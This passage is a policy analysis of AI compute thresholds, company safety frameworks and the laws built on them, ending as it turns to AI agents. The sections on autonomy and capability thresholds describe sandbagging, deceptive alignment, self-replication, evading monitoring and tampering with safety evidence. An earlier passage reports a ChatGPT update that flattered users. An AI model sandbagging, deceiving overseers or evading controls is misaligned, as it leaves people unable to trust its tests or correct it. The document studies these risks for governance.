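A developer that crosses the EU line must notify the Commission, but can argue that its model doesn't carry systemic risk after all.

After President Trump revoked the executive order, states continued to use its compute threshold. California had already used it in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and used it again in SB 53 a year later. *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of data) or reinforcement learning. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording.

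### Estimating a model's compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. To predict one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out afterwards how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

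Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is under the EU line. Meta would have had to train this model on almost 24 trillion tokens to cross it. The larger Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU line but well under the American one.

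Many developers no longer publish their models' training compute, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has to estimate it from hardware, cost or test scores. When Epoch AI checked the test-score method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It used this method to estimate 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, so with an average-sized error, the true figure could be below the EU line. Without developers' own figures, outsiders often can't check whether a company is right that a law doesn't apply to it.

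### Why compute became a weaker guide to capability

**More efficient training** lets developers build a capable model with less compute. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 correctly answered 90% of a set of competition maths problems, compared with 74% for the Llama model, which Meta had released five months earlier.

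The same thing happened with Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025. It was trained with about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, yet it solved 66% of the problems on a well-known programming test, compared with 55% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Epoch AI believes is above the EU line. As training becomes more efficient, the line therefore misses some capable models and still includes some that no longer stand out. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes Metabrain, from the oil company Aramco, at 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is more compute than either Chinese model used.

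In **distillation**, developers train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models, including one with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family, on about 800,000 examples. Most of the examples were written by R1, a version of DeepSeek's V3 that reasons at length before it answers. The fine-tuned Qwen model solved 73% of the problems from a hard American maths contest, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

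The Qwen model's original training used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the fine-tuning added little, so the compute threshold again leaves out a model it should cover. Maths problems make this method look more effective than it generally is, because a model can learn a style of reasoning from examples more easily than new facts. But a small model that reasons well can still be useful to an attacker.

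After pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, reinforcement learning can also add a lot of ability for little compute. V3 solved 39% of the problems from the same contest, and R1, built from V3 with this extra training, solved 80%. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training at $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost of V3's main training run. R1's total training compute was still far below the EU line.

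Other developers use much more compute at this stage. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as pretraining. A rule that counted only pretraining would miss about half the total, so the wording in California and New York is useful. The EU also counts compute used to improve a model before release. But an accurate count doesn't solve the problem R1 poses, because a FLOP at this stage can improve a model far more than one in pretraining.

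The compute a model uses while answering doesn't count towards any of these thresholds. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on visual puzzles at a lower compute setting and 88% with 172 times as much compute, though its training compute was the same in both tests.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a training-compute line could match one above it if it used more compute when it runs. But a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times its usual compute might not be able to use most of it well, because performance levels off until researchers find better methods. Newer models can use more of it, and the supply is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Here too, the lines cover too little, and the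 gap will probably widen.

### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI's list, which appears to end in mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks another 22 are below that threshold but can't rule them out. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight models.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also relies on Epoch AI but reports fewer models, with three above 10²⁶ and about fifteen between the two lines in May 2026. Because a model's training compute can't decrease, the lower total probably leaves out the less certain cases.

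The disagreement also affects individual models. CSIS counts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 among the three above 10²⁶, but Epoch AI's list puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵, so it meets California's definition of a frontier model only by CSIS's count. Epoch AI's list also includes a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, which CSIS doesn't count. A lawmaker who asks how many models a bill would cover can therefore get quite different answers from the same research group's data.

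Forecasts agree more closely that the number of models above these thresholds will rise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with more models crossing the thresholds each year than the year before. In a separate forecast, Epoch AI expects more than 200 above 10²⁶ by 2030.

A compute threshold that rises with the largest models would avoid most of this growth. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, about 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. A regulator could manage that number. But a rising threshold can exclude models that are still dangerous. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, when it may be below the threshold.

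### The dispute over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these thresholds in 2024. She called the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). She concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". DeepSeek's models, released a few months later, are good evidence that the link is uncertain and changing.

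Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Biology is the clearest example. Epoch AI found no biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold at that level would not identify a dangerous one. The 2023 executive order handled this better because it set a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences.

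Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as a first filter for regulators. They agree that it is only "one tool among many", but reject the argument that capability thresholds should replace it, since the two can work together. A regulator can use compute to decide which models need testing, then use the tests to decide which need safeguards. They also see promise in *effective compute*, which adjusts raw compute for improvements in training methods, and in combining compute with test results or the number of users.

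*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, likewise treats any threshold as a compromise between what should prompt scrutiny and what people can measure.

Heim and Koessler have the better argument about what compute is for, but a filter should be judged mainly by what it misses. The developer of a harmless model that is included does some unnecessary work and, in the EU, can contest the presumption, but if a dangerous model is left out, perhaps nobody tests it. This makes 10²⁵ a safer threshold than 10²⁶, though R1 shows that even the lower one can miss a model close to the best of its day. The EU's scheme therefore depends on its power to designate smaller models, for which California and New York have no equivalent.

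### Attempts to adjust the lines

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a lower compute threshold. According to the Commission's summary, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Llama 3 70B easily qualifies, so Meta has the basic duties for it, such as technical documentation, but not those for systemic risk.

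Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally also becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company can't find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

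The one-third threshold protects ordinary users of AI. A bank, for example, could fine-tune Llama on its own letters without taking on a model developer's duties. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and it usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The threshold is therefore a reasonable measure of how much work went into changing a model, but a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model became. The guidelines call it only an indicative criterion, so the Commission has some room to depart from it.

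The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that legislators dropped this clause in an amendment Hochul signed on 27 March 2026.

CSIS thinks legislators realised that developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models that the clause wouldn't cover. That is a reason to broaden the clause, but legislators left small models out altogether. The original clause wouldn't have covered DeepSeek's distilled models anyway, because R1, the model they were distilled from, was trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

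Compute thresholds are easier to change under some laws than others. The Commission can amend the EU threshold by delegated act, as it can Annex III. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed this power, according to the California State Assembly. Instead, the state's technology department will recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and these will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

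LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California that lawmakers tend to leave out updating mechanisms unless someone pushes for them. It also pointed out that a threshold can cover both too much and too little, as the EU's threshold now does with Metabrain and R1. Raising or lowering it would fix only one of those errors.

Nobody has found a good way to include the compute that a model uses while answering in a compute threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* explains that such a threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A developer can't know before release how much compute its customers will use, and may never find out if anyone can download the model. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that none attaches any duty to this kind of compute. It nevertheless describes training compute as a useful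 way to screen models before release.

### The line in late 2026

Leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That is 100 times the EU threshold and ten times the threshold in the two states. Frontier models therefore clearly exceed all of these thresholds, and the uncertain cases are smaller models.

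In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a US federal law that takes the EU's training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations as its starting point. To be covered, a developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may take less compute in future and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

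David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a threshold so far below the frontier would burden small companies and help large ones, which can afford the compliance costs. This objection would be strong against a threshold based on compute alone, but it is much weaker against Anthropic's June proposal, since few small companies earn or spend enough to be covered. However, the financial test would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

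The EU's threshold was still 10²⁵ in September 2026. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 165 models are above the threshold by the end of 2028, and the Commission has neither raised it nor hired more staff, the unit will have an average of four or five models per person to watch.

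## Dangerous-capability categories in company policies and in law, 2023 to 2026

Training compute doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. In 2023 the leading AI companies began publishing policies that classify models by dangerous abilities directly. Anthropic was the first, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

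All three policies work in much the same way. The company names an ability that could lead to a catastrophe, sets a capability threshold for it, and tests new models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes before training it further.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic can test for this by asking people to plan such a project with and without the model. Its safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers, and tighter security for the model's weights, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

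The companies set these rules in advance partly to put pressure on themselves. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, calls the policies "forcing functions". A company that can't train its next model until its security improves has a strong commercial reason to improve it.

Company policies based on dangerous-capability thresholds can cover a model whatever its size and whatever its provider says it is for. But they work only if the company chooses the right capabilities and its tests detect them.

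### The first versions

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety rules, which require laboratories to use stricter containment for more dangerous germs. The first level covered harmless systems such as chess programs. The second covered the chatbots of 2023, which could provide some dangerous information but little that a search engine couldn't find. A model would reach the third, ASL-3, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low-level ability to act autonomously. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so before it had an ASL-3 model.

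OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing one only if every rating was high or lower.

Google DeepMind set "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* records. It matched these to security levels and deployment limits, but was less definite than the other two companies about when it would stop.

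All three companies therefore started with biological weapons and autonomy. Only OpenAI started with persuasion.

### Every revision since

Anthropic logs changes at the end of its policy, and Google DeepMind lists the versions of its policy by date on its website. The table combines these with OpenAI's documents.

| Date | Document | Change to the categories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Starts with catastrophic misuse and low-level autonomy |
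| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Starts with cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Starts with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Adds AI research; demotes autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Adds deceptive alignment; drops autonomy as a separate domain; widens biosecurity to CBRN |
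| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Splits AI research into two thresholds; adds a higher CBRN threshold |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Drops persuasion; splits model autonomy; demotes nuclear and radiological weapons |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | None |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Adds harmful manipulation; broadens deceptive alignment to misalignment |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Adds misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; replaces the AI research thresholds with one for automated research; drops nuclear and radiological weapons |
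| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Redefines automated research |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Merges misalignment with machine-learning research; adds "tracked" levels in some domains |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | None |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Redefines novel chemical and biological weapons |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, in a separate document for legal duties |
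| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Redefines automated research again |

Biological weapons have been the most stable category. Cybersecurity is the most surprising, because companies still disagree about whether it needs a threshold. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks only as something to investigate, and version 3.4 has no threshold for them, even though Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Claude in 2025. Anthropic handles such misuse through its usage rules and other safeguards.

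OpenAI has had a cybersecurity threshold from the start, but for a long time it had no settled plan for a model that reached the top level, "Critical". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified a response. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework because its Astra model was nearing the Critical level. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

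Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. The category was effective for identifying a dangerous model, but OpenAI was still working out what the rating should require when the company had to apply it.

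The companies also changed what they commit to do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's first framework ruled out releasing any model rated above medium (Fortune, 2025). The second framework allows OpenAI to release a model rated high if it judges the safeguards sufficient. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. From version 3.0 onwards, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace.

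GovAI thinks being honest about this is better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would later break, but worries that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are fair. A capability can stay on the list under the same name while the company commits to doing less about it, so readers who compare only the category names would miss the most important change in Anthropic's policy.

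### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's first framework rated a model critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. No model came close to that level, and GPT-4o only just reached medium in August 2024. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o's political writing was more persuasive than human writing in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall. OpenAI also compared its models' arguments with replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. By early 2025, its models ranked around the 80th to 90th percentile of the human writers.

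OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion that April. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. A tracked risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm had to be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

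Persuasion fits OpenAI's criteria badly. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Propaganda usually works gradually, and people can answer it. Anthropic had also left persuasion out of its policy in 2024, because it thought researchers did not yet understand the risk well enough.

Google DeepMind (2025) reached the opposite conclusion and added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The EU's Code of Practice, published two months earlier, treats manipulation similarly. It addresses manipulation of large populations and important decision-makers, as well as effects on democracy and fundamental rights that OpenAI's measure of deaths and financial losses would not capture.

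Several large experiments show that AI models can persuade people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that weren't ties. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human.

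Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 models. Using people's personal details made little difference to persuasiveness. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more so. Both methods tended to make the models less accurate.

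AI persuasion can have lasting and beneficial effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. This complicates a capability threshold for persuasion, because the same skill can correct a false belief or create one.

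The experiments also leave out much of what a propagandist has to do. Their participants were paid to have a conversation, while a real campaign has to get people's attention first. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert influence operations that had used its models, none of which appeared to have gained a substantially larger audience as a result.

OpenAI was therefore right that persuasion had not caused harm on the scale of its other categories, and that usage rules can deal with some of it. But the study by Hackenburg and colleagues is a good reason to test models for persuasiveness before release. If a developer's training can make a model 50% more persuasive and less truthful, the developer is in the best position to detect the change. Monitoring for influence operations would not reveal it until people were already using the model.

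Neither position addresses the closely related problem of models that flatter users. Ten days after OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, it released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that it endorsed users' bad ideas and encouraged their anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and acknowledged that its release tests had not specifically measured this behavior. A test of whether a model can change someone's mind would probably have missed the problem too, because the model was agreeing with people.

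In May 2026 OpenAI addressed manipulation again, in a Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). The new document is meant to show how OpenAI's practices meet California's law and the EU Code, and it covers harmful manipulation because the Code does. A company can therefore drop a category from its own policy and still have to assess that risk for regulators.

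### How "autonomy" came apart

OpenAI's original model autonomy category combined several different abilities. A model could reach the critical level by surviving and copying itself on the internet with little human instruction, by stealing its own weights, or by doing AI research entirely by itself. A model might do any one of these without the others, and each would need a different test.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) separated them:

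| New heading | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | Speeding up or automating AI research | Tracked, with thresholds |
| Long-range autonomy | Pursuing a goal over a long series of steps | Research category |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources | Research category |
| Sandbagging | Deliberately doing badly on tests | Research category |
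| Undermining safeguards | Disabling or evading monitoring and other controls | Research category |

OpenAI studies research categories because they might lead to severe harm, but they don't yet meet its criteria for tracking and don't trigger safeguards by themselves. Replication had been enough for a critical rating in 2023, so making it a research category was a considerable demotion.

Six months earlier, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy had changed replication from a trigger for ASL-3 to a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. The first version would have applied ASL-3 to a model with basic abilities to replicate and adapt, but Anthropic had since decided that the abilities it originally had in mind would not justify the stronger safeguards. Its early tests used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude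 Opus 4.5 later fell within that range.

Google DeepMind's framework also initially covered models that could rent computers and run copies of themselves. In February 2025 the company replaced this category with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* records that the framework covers how to detect and monitor for this. The thresholds depend on whether a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough to undermine human control. The April 2026 version merged the misalignment and machine-learning research categories, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

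The merger makes some sense, because a deceptive model could do the most damage inside an AI company. Anthropic gives the same reason in version 3.4 for its own category of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A model with extensive access could alter how the company trains its successors or tamper with evidence about whether they are safe.

Splitting the autonomy category helped testers, but it also meant that replication stopped triggering safeguards just as models were getting better at it. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills needed for replication, such as buying computing time and copying weights. The best model succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half of the tasks in 15 of the 20 groups, though it still struggled with some essential steps.

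Sandbagging is mainly a reason to distrust test results in every other category, so it doesn't really belong beside them. A model that hides its ability in chemistry, for example, could receive a low rating for weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its risk assessment, the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

The new headings also hide differences between companies' thresholds. OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only a doubling of the rate of progress. One company could therefore announce it had crossed its threshold while another, with equally capable models, truthfully said it had not.

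### When a test can't rule out a threshold

A model that fails an easy test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a pass is harder to interpret because the test may be much easier than causing real harm. After a pass, a company can look for a harder test, treat the threshold as crossed, or rely on its staff's judgement, and Anthropic has done all three.

The first important case was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. In one test, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, and the scores were uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Anthropic's policy didn't specify how large a difference would count as significant help.

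Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time with Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out. Requiring safeguards in that situation was sensible, because inconveniencing some biologists with unnecessary filters is less harmful than leaving out filters that could stop someone from causing an epidemic.

AI research capability proved harder to assess. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. But it said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. These included asking its own researchers whether the model could replace a junior colleague. As a precaution, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk, much as it would have had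 to if the model had crossed the threshold.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that threshold with a higher one. Under the current wording, the threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. A sceptic could say that Anthropic raised the threshold just as a model reached it. In the new policy's favour, it puts sabotage risk in a separate category, so reports on that risk no longer depend on the research threshold.

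Outside testers were having the same difficulty. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks alone. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

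Anthropic's newer threshold avoids some of this by measuring the company's progress rather than one model's test results. Progress in AI multiplies, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. If g is the normal gain in a year and a is the acceleration, the gain becomes:

G = gᵃ

Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold combined gain. At twice that rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9²).

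In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In Anthropic's example, that would be a gain of about 76 rather than 81, and the estimates are too rough to settle a difference that small. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

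On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole.

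Using forecasts makes sense here, since benchmark results reflect research that has already happened. But outsiders have little to check, because Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much faster it expects progress to be, and it had redacted forecasts from the material METR could discuss publicly.

When the threshold is crossed, the policy calls for ambitious security projects, detailed logs of AI development, systematic checks for misaligned behaviour and outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic commits to delaying its models only in certain situations, for instance if it clearly leads all its competitors and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". By then it had revised the threshold twice in five months.

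### From company policy to law

Legislators drew on these policies when they wrote rules for the most capable models. The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

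- **CBRN:** making it easier to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or making them worse.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on a power grid.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

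Signatories of the Code must define levels for these risks by what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. The companies already used this method, but regulators can now ask about it. The Code also groups under loss of control much of what the companies had split into separate categories. It mentions self-replication, self-improvement, deception and resistance to changed goals as possible sources of that risk.

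California and New York took a different approach and defined the harm.

| Document | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed (June 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |

Meeting the figure in either column is enough in each case. New York's amendment of March 2026 largely replaced its definition with California's. The two states' figures are much lower than OpenAI's, so an incident could count as catastrophic under state law without being severe under OpenAI's policy. Anthropic avoids the conflict by using "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense in its policy and addressing California's definition in a separate document.

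Under SB 53, the harm must also come from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The original New York bill covered a wider range of crimes. It included anything a model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. Both definitions suit AI agents better than most earlier categories do, because they depend on what a system does and whether anyone is supervising it.

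California's SB 53 does not list manipulation as a risk. If a model helped a party mislead millions of voters, this would fall under one of the EU Code's four main risks, but SB 53 would not normally cover it, because nobody dies and no property is lost. Fraud by an unsupervised model might qualify as theft if people lost more than $1 billion and the losses counted as a single incident.

That requirement also excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a popular chatbot gave bad medical advice that injured one person a week for two years, about a hundred people would be hurt, but each in a separate incident. Medical advice isn't among the listed routes either.

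### Four risks or thirteen

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of concerns. It sorts the risks described in 86 documents, selected from 1,781 screened, into 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. It also identifies 50 sources of these risks, such as competition between developers and gaps in knowledge of how models work.

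The lists differ partly because the Code mostly names ways that a model can cause harm, while Uuk and colleagues mostly name the part of society that suffers it. Manipulation, for example, could damage both democracy and information. Uuk and colleagues' control category matches the Code's loss of control fairly well, and their security category covers much of cyber offence and CBRN. But their categories for discrimination, the economy, the environment and concentrated power have no real counterpart among the Code's four.

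The best argument for a short list is that every mandatory category needs tests, thresholds and people who understand the subject. Developers have struggled to make even the automated research threshold workable. Before release, a developer can test whether its model helps with a pathogen, but not how the model will affect wages, which depends on how thousands of employers use it and what other companies sell. If the list included such risks, developers might produce long reports that no one could check.

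A literature review is also a poor guide to priorities, because it shows which risks researchers write about, not how likely or serious each one is. Uuk and colleagues set out to map the field, so this limits how regulators should use their list but is not a fault in it.

A list limited to sudden catastrophes can exclude serious harm because it is gradual or hard to measure. The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six risks, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research. Automated research remains as part of the loss-of-control risk, but the drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list. The AI Act's high-risk tier covers biased hiring tools, for example, but a general model can treat groups unfairly in many uses outside that tier.

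The drafters compromised by making the four a minimum and requiring signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. A short list of required tests with an open duty to look further is a better design than either list alone. Its weakness is that each company decides which other risks are serious enough to count, and has little incentive to add to its own work. To counter this, regulators could ask a developer to explain briefly why it has set aside each of the 13 categories.

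## AI agents and the schemes written before them, 2023 to 2026

The EU Code of Practice, the state laws and the AI companies' own policies deal mostly with catastrophes. A business that uses an AI agent usually has the more ordinary worry that the agent will do something foolish with its access. Most schemes were slow to cover this risk, though some people anticipated it.

In February 2023, Chan, Salganik and colleagues published *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They treated agency as a matter of degree and named four characteristics that increase it. A system is more agentic if nobody has to specify how it should reach a goal, if its actions take effect without a person in between, if it behaves as though pursuing an objective, and if it plans far ahead. For example, a program that drafts and sends letters is more agentic than one that only drafts them. Liu, Saxena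 and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, summarise the argument as being that harm becomes more likely and more severe as people give a system more agency.

Security specialists reached a similar view that year. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, put "excessive agency" eighth on its 2023 list of risks for applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM08* covers damaging actions that follow from a model's unexpected output, whatever made the model go wrong. OWASP traces the problem to three root causes. For an agent that only needs to read supplier records, they might look like this:

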